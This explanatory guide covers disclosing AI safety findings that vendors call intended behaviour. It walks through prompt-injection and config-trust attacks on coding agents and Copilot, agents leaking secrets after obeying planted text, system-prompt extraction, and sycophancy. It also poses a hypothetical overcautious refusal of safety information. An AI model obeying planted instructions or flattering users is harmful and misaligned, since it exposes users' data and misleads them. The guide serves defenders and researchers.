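# Disclosing AI safety findings: when to tell the vendor, the package maintainer or the public about behaviour said to be by design

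## What does disclosing a finding about an AI system involve?

In computer security, disclosure means telling the company that makes a product, the people who run it, or the public about a weakness in it. Security researchers have long-standing practices for disclosing weaknesses in ordinary software. These practices often don't suit findings about AI systems, because the company behind the system says it intends the behaviour and has no obligation to fix it. The finder then has no fix to wait for, but still has to decide whom to tell.

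In May 2026, for example, the security firm Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, a finding about coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code on a developer's own computer. Four of them (Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI) ask the developer whether to trust a software project's folder. If the developer agrees, they start the helper programs listed in a configuration file in the project. The default answer is "yes", so a stranger's project can run a command on the developer's machine, with the developer's full access, after one press of the Enter key. Anthropic declined the report. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the company holds that a developer who trusts a folder has consented to everything in it, so anything that runs afterwards is intended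 behaviour.

It is not obvious who should have heard about this problem first, because three groups could act on it. The four companies could each reword their prompt, or stop letting a project approve its own helper programs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard through which agents start and talk to such programs, could write a rule for every product that uses it. Developers could refuse to open strangers' projects in a coding agent, or open them only on a machine that holds nothing valuable, but they would first have to know about the problem, and nobody has a list of developers to notify.

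### The steps of coordinated disclosure

The usual practice for software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling those who can fix the problem first, and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the standard handbook. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

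Disclosure begins when a finder notices a problem and records enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises companies to let researchers test widely but exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

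The finder then reports privately to the vendor, the company that can change the product for all its users. If the product is an open-source package, the report goes to its maintainer, the person or group that looks after the code, often without pay. CERT/CC counts both as vendors because it defines a vendor as anyone who created or maintains the product. A finder who gets no reply, or whose finding affects many companies, can bring in a coordinator. A coordinator is a neutral body, such as CERT/CC, that passes the report to all affected parties and helps them agree on timing.

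The recipient then triages the report, checking that it is accurate and ranking it against other work. CISA and its partners suggest a first reply within two or three business days. They also warn vendors judging the risk not to assume that customers have followed the recommended security settings. At triage, a vendor may also reply that it intends the behaviour. The remaining steps assume that it has not given this answer.

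If the vendor accepts the report, it writes a fix or a workaround, and the reporter tests it. Meanwhile, both sides keep the matter private. This embargo overlaps with triage and repair, and the two sides negotiate its length. A short embargo may leave users exposed without a patch, while a long one gives attackers more time to find the same weakness. Each additional party that knows about the weakness also makes a leak more likely.

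Publication ends the embargo. The vendor, the reporter and any coordinator issue advisories, simultaneously if possible, which is the stated goal of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The vendor also obtains a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The deployer, whoever runs the product for its own users, then has to install the fix. A company that hosts its own AI model is both vendor and deployer, so it can release and install the fix in one step. A coding agent on a developer's laptop, however, stays exposed until the laptop has the new version.

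### From private reports to the 90-day deadline

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. For much of that time, researchers have argued over who should control the publication date. Supporters of private disclosure held that any detail released before a fix helps attackers, so the vendor should decide. Supporters of full disclosure wanted everything published immediately, because vendors who faced no publicity had little reason to hurry.

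Many researchers now follow a compromise in which the vendor gets a fixed deadline. The 90-day version was made popular by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. Google's researchers had used private disclosure for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now gives a vendor 90 days. If users get a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days of grace for a vendor that has a patch nearly ready. The limit is seven days for a weakness that attackers are already using.

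Evidence up to July 2025 supports the deadline. Of 2,131 reports, vendors fixed 95.5 per cent in time, and Google had extended the deadline in only ten cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which vendor had received it, for which product, and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) described this change as a trial, and it was still running in November 2026, when the team listed a report that Apple had received on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

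Two details in the policy matter for findings about intended behaviour. The 95.5 per cent covers only reports with the status "New" or "Fixed", so it leaves out those that a vendor refused to fix. When a vendor refuses, the team immediately publishes the technical details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss. Google Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed weakness does little for attackers, because a typical report covers one link in a longer chain and the rest takes a lot of work to build. The team makes an exception for design flaws and logic errors, which need little further work and which opportunistic attackers therefore prefer. Much of what AI vendors call intended behaviour is of that kind, so the argument applies to it only in part.

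### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

A report is easily misunderstood when the two sides use the same word for different things. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI problems, defines four terms.

A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It is the broadest of the four. A chatbot that states invented facts with confidence has a flaw, even if no one means harm and no one has yet been harmed. The wording is close to CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, which covers only security policy. Adding safety and other undesirable effects extends the definition to bias, bad advice and most of what AI safety researchers study.

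A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An imaging model that reads scans less accurately for patients of one race is a hazard from the day a hospital installs it, even without an attacker. Longpre and colleagues define vulnerability word for word the same way, adding only that security professionals use this term where safety engineers say "hazard". In practice, the difference is whether an adversary is involved, and their form includes an early question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. An email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message is vulnerable in this sense. It is also vulnerable in the stricter sense that security teams apply, because someone can exploit it to break a security promise that the product makes.

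An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes one in which three malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, planted start-up commands for Claude Code. The commands ran each time a developer reopened an affected project.

### The layers of an AI product

The right recipient also depends on which part of the product has the problem, because different people control different parts of an agent. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. For disclosure, it helps to divide the tools further into shared standards and individual packages, because these have different owners.

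| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces text and decisions | The vendor that trained it |
| Harness | The software around the model, which turns its output into actions and holds the permissions | The vendor of the agent, which need not be the vendor of the model |
| Protocol or development kit | Shared rules and code for connecting agents to tools | The maintainers of the standard |
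| Third-party package | A separately published component, such as a database connector | Its maintainer |
| Deployment | The machines, accounts, data and settings around the product | The deployer |

The harness is the least familiar of these. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects anything outside itself. Anthropic says of its own products that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

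In the TrustFall case, the helper program starts before the model has processed anything, so retraining the model would not help. The harness matters most, and products differ in what they show the user. Gemini CLI names each helper program in its prompt, whereas Claude Code dropped an earlier warning that a project could run code this way, along with the option to trust the folder but leave the helpers off. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol have proposed requiring products with one-click installation to show the start-up command and get the user's consent. Administrators at companies that deploy these tools can also centrally switch off a project's ability to approve its own helpers, although Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that few do.

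### Three routes, often in combination

A finder can report to a vendor, who can change the model and the harness, or to a maintainer, who can change shared standards and packages. The finder can also publish, which is the only way to reach deployers they cannot identify. Publishing so that deployers can protect themselves, whether or not a fix exists, is called defensive publication.

Finders who know only one of these routes tend to use it badly. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre, the MIT doctoral student who co-led the FLARE-AI work, said that people usually either email the developer about a flaw and hear nothing more, or post it on social media to shame the company. Neither approach reliably gets the problem fixed.

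The routes work better in sequence. The security company Mindgard found that three coding agents keep trusting a project after its configuration has changed, and in February 2026 it reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three closed the report without treating it as a bug. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* then made the finding public, with the vendors' reasons and a rebuttal of each. Adversa AI also began with a private report, to Anthropic alone, and tested the other three agents only after Anthropic rejected it. Adversa found the same behaviour in all four and decided that reports to single vendors no longer suited the problem, because "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". This argument is sound for the convention but weaker for the prompts, which differ between the four products and which each vendor could rewrite alone.

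### Where AI strains the old model

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a weakness is either present or absent, that a fix removes it, and that everyone can tell what the product should do. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI systems, though a given product may not weaken all of them.

Model behaviour is probabilistic. A conventional bug appears whenever the right conditions hold, but a model, as Longpre and colleagues note, has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. The same request may produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next forty times. For this reason Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports about model output to state how often the bad output appears. A single screenshot is not enough. Suppose a request produces a harmful answer in 2 per cent of independent attempts. A vendor's analyst who tries it 20 times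 has a 67 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of seeing nothing wrong and closing the report. After a repair, the analyst would need about 150 clean attempts in a row to rule out a rate of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. Vendors can also change a hosted model without any visible change of version, so a finding may become impossible to reproduce within days. TrustFall has none of these problems because it works every time, as an ordinary software bug would.

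Fixes are often partial, even in the ordinary code around the model. Adversa AI counts three patches to Claude Code between October 2025 and March 2026, each for a different way a project's own settings could work against the developer. Each patch closed the reported path, but Claude Code still generally accepted such settings. Adversa AI sees a pattern in these cases, while Anthropic distinguishes them by whether the developer has answered the trust prompt. The October patch stopped programs from starting *before* the answer, which Anthropic counts as a violation, whereas TrustFall begins after it. OpenAI went further on one path in Codex, which now asks the developer to approve the exact text of each command that a project attaches to events such as the start of a session, and asks again if the text changes. However, Datadog's researchers reported in August 2026 that a project could still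 start a program through its list of helper programs, which gets no second review.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, because often nobody has written it down where users would see it. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw allows for an implicit policy, and reasonable people can disagree about what a product implicitly promises. Claude Code's prompt, for example, asks whether the developer created the project or trusts it. Anthropic reads a "yes" as consent to run whatever the project's configuration lists. Adversa AI argues that most people would take it as trust in the code inside the folder, and would not expect it to start programs with access to the rest of the machine. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol state their intent more openly, in a security policy that lists intentional behaviours they do not count as vulnerabilities. A researcher can check a finding against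 that list before contacting anyone.

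## When is a behaviour a design choice and when is it a vulnerability?

Where no such list exists, a finder usually learns what the vendor intended from the reply to a report. The reply often amounts to "this is by design", which vendors use to mean any of four things: they want the behaviour and have documented it; they know of a weakness and have accepted it; the report falls outside their reward programme or threat model (the set of attacks they try to defend against); or nobody knows how to solve the problem. Any of these can be true while the behaviour still harms people.

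### What "by design" can mean

A vendor's claim that a behaviour is intended is easiest to check when the intent is documented. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide a structured plan, and it violates the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The example shows what OpenAI intends, but a public-health researcher could accept that and still object to the behaviour because of the harm tobacco does.

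An accepted risk is a weakness that the vendor admits but keeps, usually because removing it would take away something users value. The code editor Cursor had an auto-run mode in which agents could run command files on a user's machine without explicit permission. Researchers at Nvidia reported this to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in May 2025, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Anysphere responded by letting users switch the mode off. Anyone who leaves it on faces the same risk as before, whether or not they know about the report.

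When a vendor calls a finding "out of scope", that affects who will look at the report and whether anyone will pay for it. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks in the tester's own session, but Google pointed finders to a separate channel for reporting them. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a type of weakness it is already working to mitigate broadly, so a report can fall outside its AI bounty even though the weakness is real.

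The claim that a problem is unsolved is often true, and it usually concerns prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the victim's model obeys them while reading it. Microsoft calls this an inherent risk of modern language models and says that detecting it with certainty is an open research problem. Limiting the harm is easier than preventing the injection. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could leak a user's data through images in a model's output, Microsoft blocked that route completely, then blocked similar ones such as certain untrusted links. Injection remained possible, and Microsoft says it designs its systems assuming that some attempts will succeed.

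### Four questions, in order

A finder can separate these claims by answering four questions in a fixed order:

1. Did the vendor promise a boundary, and did the behaviour cross it?
2. Has the vendor documented the behaviour where users see it?
3. Does an attacker gain something they did not already have?
4. Could a specific change remove it?

A boundary is a promise that some person or program cannot do a particular thing. For example, one customer cannot read another's files, or a command cannot reach outside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what code can touch. Vendors make such promises in documentation, security policies and permission prompts. They also make them through settings, because offering an option to forbid an action implies that the option works. If someone can exploit the behaviour to cross a promised boundary, it is a vulnerability even if the vendor has no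 fix, and "by design" is the wrong answer to the report. This is why the question about boundaries comes first. The finder should quote the promise and record its date.

However, the vendor writes its own promises, so a company that promises little will rarely break them. The other questions partly make up for this.

Documentation matters most when users see it as they make a decision. Researchers read security policies, but a developer about to press Enter is unlikely to have read one. If users can see what will happen and can decline, the vendor has a good claim that the behaviour is a design choice. If the vendor first explains the behaviour in writing when it replies to the finder, it may still have intended the behaviour, but users never had the chance to agree to it.

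The finder can judge what an attacker gains by comparing what the attacker could do before and after exploiting the behaviour. Coaxing a model into repeating something already on the web gains an attacker little, which is why Google excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. An attacker who makes a stranger's assistant forward private email gains a great deal, even if no vendor ever promised that this could not happen. Some findings involve no attacker. These may still be flaws or hazards, but they belong with the people who shape the model's behaviour, since a security team has nobody to defend against.

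The finder's request should depend on whether a specific change is possible. If another product already behaves better, the finder can cite it and ask for the same behaviour. If nobody knows how to remove the behaviour, the finder can ask for limits on the damage and a clear warning. How easy a behaviour is to fix is poor evidence of how serious it is, because some harmless oddities take one line to fix and some serious weaknesses have no known fix.

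In TrustFall, one answer favours the vendor, since nothing crosses a boundary on Anthropic's reading of consent. The other three favour the finder, because Claude Code's prompt does not name the helper programs, a stranger gains the developer's access, and Gemini CLI's prompt shows that a specific change is possible. The finder therefore has a weak case for a CVE but a strong case for changing the prompt and warning developers.

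### Google's category for risky features

Google has defined an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when someone uses it in an unexpected way. According to Google, a security vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, so the company would often keep the feature and add protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale.

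One of Google's examples is a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. The feature is deliberate and useful, but without a cap on lookups, a spammer could submit huge lists and build a database of the app's users. The remedy is to add a quota and keep the feature. Google also distinguished abuse techniques from individual cases of abuse. A method for shifting a business's rating on Google Maps with a flood of undetected fake reviews qualified for a reward, but a report that one business seemed to have fake ratings did not.

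Google scored these reports on impact and probability. Impact covered the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what an attacker would need beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337. Google warned that assessment could take longer than for an ordinary bug, because staff had to examine existing defences and work out what would motivate an abuser.

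The category lets a vendor say a feature is intentional and still accept that it owes users some protection. TrustFall would fit it well, since the feature is deliberate and the missing safeguard is an informative prompt. The category is less useful where nobody acts in bad faith, because Google tied the risk to features that people could misuse maliciously. It does not cover a model that gives sincere users bad advice.

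### What a published specification can prove

Disputes over intent are shorter when the vendor has written its intent down. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

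A finder should look first at how much authority a passage in the Spec carries. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked "root" rules highest, so no developer or user can override them. Rules that only OpenAI can change rank next, followed by developer instructions and then user instructions. Some of the Spec's own defaults have user-level authority, and only an explicit request can override them. Others are guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly accepted some swearing. Text in web pages, files and tool results has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in October 2026.

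These ranks often show whether a behaviour is intended. A model that swears while playing a pirate is following the Spec, but one that obeys a command hidden in a web page is not. OpenAI could fairly call the second behaviour unsolved, but not intended.

The Spec has limits as evidence. OpenAI says it covers the model and leaves out much of the surrounding product, such as memory features and monitoring, so it would prove little about TrustFall. It also describes a target, usually zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. The October 2026 revision may also have made departures from the Spec harder to prove, because OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that two readers should be able to agree on whether an answer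 follows it.

### When the model departs from its specification

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, for several reasons. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave badly in a new situation. Sometimes training teaches a behaviour that contradicts the Spec, which OpenAI treats as "a serious bug" and resolves by correcting the behaviour or amending the Spec.

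A finder who reports a departure from the Spec can therefore hold the vendor to its own standard. The report should identify the dated version of the Spec, the passage and its level of authority, the model tested, and how often the departure occurs. The version matters because OpenAI revises the text often. It issued one version on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October one, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A mismatch in the first weeks after a revision may only mean that OpenAI has not yet trained the model to follow the new version.

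OpenAI also measures compliance itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, which leaves room for outside researchers to test one statement thoroughly.

OpenAI may respond by rewriting the passage to match the model's behaviour. The model then complies with the passage, and a finder who still thinks the behaviour is harmful is disagreeing with OpenAI's policy.

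### When the specification is the problem

In the October 2026 revision, controlling side effects, meaning the unrequested consequences of a model's actions, changed from a root rule to a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. thezvi regretted the change, but reported an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. A researcher who believes the change makes agents more dangerous would have to show that the waivers lead to damage, especially to people who never agreed to them. Showing that a model lets a user waive the principle would not be enough, since OpenAI now intends that.

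OpenAI invited comments on the values and trade-offs in the new version of its Model Spec, Infobae reported. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted changes where they did not. The company still decides which objections to accept, so a finder whose objection fails has no further appeal inside OpenAI and may need to persuade the public.

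### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The Verge Today quotes OpenAI as admitting that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. OpenAI had already opposed sycophancy in its Model Spec, and an earlier expansion of that document to 63 pages was meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

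Sycophancy crosses no security boundary, but it can break a vendor's published promise about how its model will behave. In OpenAI's published rules for its models, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. The October 2026 version gives the example of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report the views of supporters and critics, and should not quietly slant the news to suit the user. If the user openly asks for a partisan reading, the same slant is by design.

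Sycophancy is a flaw rather than a vulnerability because no attacker gains anything from it, so a security team can reasonably decline a report of it. OpenAI removed the worst of the behaviour in 2025 by withdrawing one update, but no single change would remove the broader tendency, which comes partly from training on what people approve of. The finder should report it as a departure from OpenAI's Model Spec, include how often it occurs, and send the report to whoever handles model behaviour.

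OpenAI argued in 2025 that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and that qualities such as supportiveness have unintended side effects. That is a fair reason for a model to be warm, but OpenAI itself separates warmth from dishonesty and wants its models to be polite without telling white lies against the user's interest. A finder should therefore test whether the substance of an answer changes to please the user, because a friendly tone alone is weak evidence of a vulnerability. If the vendor has published no specification, the finder would have to rely on an implicit promise that an assistant answers honestly.

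### The Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026 Microsoft declined four reports about its Copilot assistant from John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer. TecnetOne, an IT security company, says they covered direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that guide the assistant), a way around Copilot's limits on uploaded file types, and command execution inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft as closing the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

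Microsoft judged the behaviours against its "bug bar", its public criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. It found that they crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody extra privileges or unauthorised access to data.

This reasoning is strongest for the commands. An isolated environment exists so that code can run without reaching anything else, so Russell would have needed to show code getting out. The upload limit is less clear. The person who evades it is the one uploading the file, so the published accounts don't show anyone else losing protection. If Microsoft had promised a company's administrators that the limit would keep certain files out of Copilot, evading it would be a vulnerability, because the administrators would have lost that protection.

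Whether exposure of a system prompt counts as a vulnerability depends on what the prompt contains. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, holds that exposure is not a vulnerability in itself. It becomes a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces security rules, or if knowing the prompt helps someone get past other controls. OWASP adds that attackers can infer many of the prompt's rules anyway by watching how the model responds. Under its 2025 rules, Google similarly accepted reports of an extracted prompt only when the prompt contained sensitive information.

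Microsoft's argument about the user's own session is weakest for indirect injection, where the session belongs to the victim but the instructions come from somebody else. The classification then depends on what those instructions can make Copilot do. Russell reported that Microsoft's system prompt was exposed, with no loss of the victim's data, and on that evidence Microsoft's classification holds. It would not hold for an injection that sent the victim's files to a stranger.

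Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs that Copilot accepts. If so, Microsoft could tighten its checks and cannot attribute all four behaviours to the general limits of language models. But the comparison doesn't show that anybody was at risk, so Russell had good grounds to ask for an improvement and weaker grounds to call the behaviours vulnerabilities.

Microsoft does act when Copilot exposes a victim's data. About a week after Russell's disclosure, it patched a flaw that an attacker could exploit after a single click by the victim. The attacker's server could then query Copilot in the background and extract the victim's location, recently accessed files and past conversations, according to HackingPassion.

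Later in 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about its own guardrails and learned more with each answer. This led them to a chain of three vulnerabilities, to which Microsoft assigned a CVE and a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Information about an assistant's rules may be harmless on its own but still help an attacker build something harmful. If a vendor rejects a report of such a leak, the finder therefore has reason to look for a vulnerability that the leak helps to exploit, and to report again if they find one.

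### Agent workflows and an unenforced restriction

In July 2026 Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, published findings about the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested them on the vendors' own code repositories, in the configurations the vendors ship by default. In these workflows, an agent reads an outsider's proposed code change before any person does, and it can run commands and post the results in public. *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, from Help Net Security, describes how text in the proposal could steer the agent. The agent approved a command because it looked harmless, then published the output because that was the default. In Anthropic's workflow, this exposed secrets.

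Google's case is the clearest. Meged used the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that handle untrusted material, but Gemini CLI did not enforce a configured restriction when the command ran. This was a vulnerability because operators should be able to rely on such a restriction, and outsiders could exploit its failure. Google treated it as a vulnerability in an advisory with a severity of 10.0, the highest score on the standard scale.

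Meged called injection "just the delivery mechanism" and placed the vulnerabilities in the harness, which made decisions about trust and passed them along without rechecking them. No one knows how to stop a model from ever obeying planted text, but a programmer can make a harness enforce a setting, so Google could not have excused the vulnerabilities by saying that prompt injection is unsolved.

Anthropic also treated the problems Meged reported as vulnerabilities, patching them and paying bounties over several rounds. Meged said the fixes were not inadequate or lazy, and that each closed the specific hole. He also learned from each patch where the line between safe and unsafe now lay, and so where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets through a channel that used no outside connection and left no logs.

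These separate bugs stemmed from a design assumption that a command judged safe at one stage remains safe at the next. Meged argues that the harness should check trust again wherever it relies on an earlier decision. He thinks Anthropic was right to pay, but that paying for each bypass suggests the matter is closed while the underlying exposure remains. A finder in this position should write up the bug and the assumption behind it separately, because a patch for the bug will otherwise seem to fix both.

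OpenAI's Codex CLI is harder to classify. Its sandbox protects a list of file locations, but when several stages of a workflow share a workspace, one stage can write something that the next reads as trusted. The sandbox may have protected everything on its list. Most operators, though, would expect a sandbox to stop an early stage that handles a stranger's text from influencing a later stage with greater permissions. An attacker gains that influence, and a specific change could remove it, so the finder has good reason to report a vulnerability. The report should focus on what the later stage can do, because OpenAI could easily defend the contents of the list.

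Meged demonstrated the problem live at the Black Hat security conference in August, using it to steal secrets and run arbitrary commands (Witts, 2026: *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). Because the same problem appears in all three vendors' agents, Meged suspects it comes from an assumption shared across the industry.

### A refusal policy that a researcher thinks harmful

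Suppose a researcher finds that a model refuses to tell worried parents how much of a household medicine is dangerous to a child. The researcher should first check whether the vendor's refusal policy calls for this. OpenAI, for example, said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason for its models to refuse, so a refusal on any other ground departs from the Spec. The refusal might also break OpenAI's commitment to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT. The researcher could report it as a bug on either basis.

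If the policy calls for the refusal, the vendor has documented it and no attacker benefits from it. The vendor could remove it with a specific change, by rewriting the rule and retraining the model, but under a more open policy the model would also answer people who mean harm. Answering the four questions only establishes that the refusal is a design behaviour, and the researcher then has to argue about the trade-off.

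A researcher may also object that a policy permits too much. The main question is then what an attacker gains. Google's 2025 rules excluded answers to harmful questions that were already available online. That standard is sensible for a single fact but less convincing when a model saves an attacker weeks of skilled work by combining and adapting scattered material, so a finder should measure the whole task and not only the individual answers.

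OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that a model rarely knows a user's full situation and that intelligence alone cannot decide between competing values. The company also argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate what models should refuse, and the models would decide for themselves. This is a good argument for having a public policy, but it does not show that any particular line is in the right place. A researcher can challenge a line with evidence about who is refused and what those people do next, and can propose new wording. The Spec already illustrates many of its lines with pairs of compliant and violating answers, so OpenAI could easily compare a proposal in that form with the current text.

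## What happens to a report sent to the vendor?

Large AI vendors usually run several reporting channels with different rules about what they accept, so one team may reward a finding that another would reject. The finder has to choose a channel before anyone has judged the finding, and the choice affects what they can earn, whom they may tell, and whether the company has promised not to sue them.

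### Google

In October 2025 Google moved AI issues out of its abuse programme and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. A report belongs there if interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The top base reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Google pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also lists rewards for reporting leaks of sensitive information, theft of a model's parameters and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment.

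Google's bug bounty program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers want. But according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google does reward indirect prompt injections that harm someone else, such as a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do things the recipient never intended. A tester who types instructions into their own session (direct prompt injection) can't claim a reward because they have harmed nobody else.

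Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants these reports to come through the feedback buttons in its products, because the buttons also record the model version and the user's context. Its safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

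Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried the buttons and report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. On a separate form for unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither the buttons nor the form has a place to describe the method behind a bad answer. Google's reasoning therefore suits reports of a single bad answer, where version and context matter most, but not reports of a universal jailbreak, where the main thing to report is the method.

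Google has made a better argument about grading, though less prominently. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates. Duplicates would be a serious problem, since one of the jailbreak article's two authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports across its programmes as in 2023. These numbers are a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a company can accept a report without paying for it.

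### OpenAI

OpenAI runs separate public programmes for security and safety. It pays for conventional vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex through the Security Bug Bounty. On 25 March it opened the Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The rules cover design issues that could lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This is the most useful rule in any of the programmes for reporting intended behaviour, because a finding can be in scope even if OpenAI meant the product to work that way.

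OpenAI pays much less for safety reports than for security reports. The Safety Bug Bounty's top reward is $7,500. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). This gives a finder with a borderline case a strong incentive to call it a security problem. A mislabelled report can still reach the right programme, because staff from both programmes triage the safety reports and can pass a report from one to the other.

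For attacks in which planted text hijacks someone's agent, the finder must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. This threshold screens out flukes, but it doesn't account for how many agents an attack could reach. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time falls below the threshold, yet it would hijack about 300 agents if it reached those of 1,000 people.

The threshold is also hard to apply to borderline attacks. If an attack really works 60 per cent of the time and an analyst tries it ten times, there is a 17 per cent chance that the analyst sees fewer than five successes and concludes that it falls short. With 40 attempts, the chance of fewer than 20 successes drops to about 7 per cent, so a finder with a borderline result should run a long series and report all of it. The forum post criticises the bar as far too high, but also quotes a softer passage from the programme's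 rules, which says OpenAI accepts a less reliable attack if its impact is high and the researcher can show that it was not a one-off.

OpenAI normally excludes jailbreaks from both of its public programmes, but handles some of them in private ones. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder who can name a specific change might meet the second condition, but one who reports general sycophancy probably could not.

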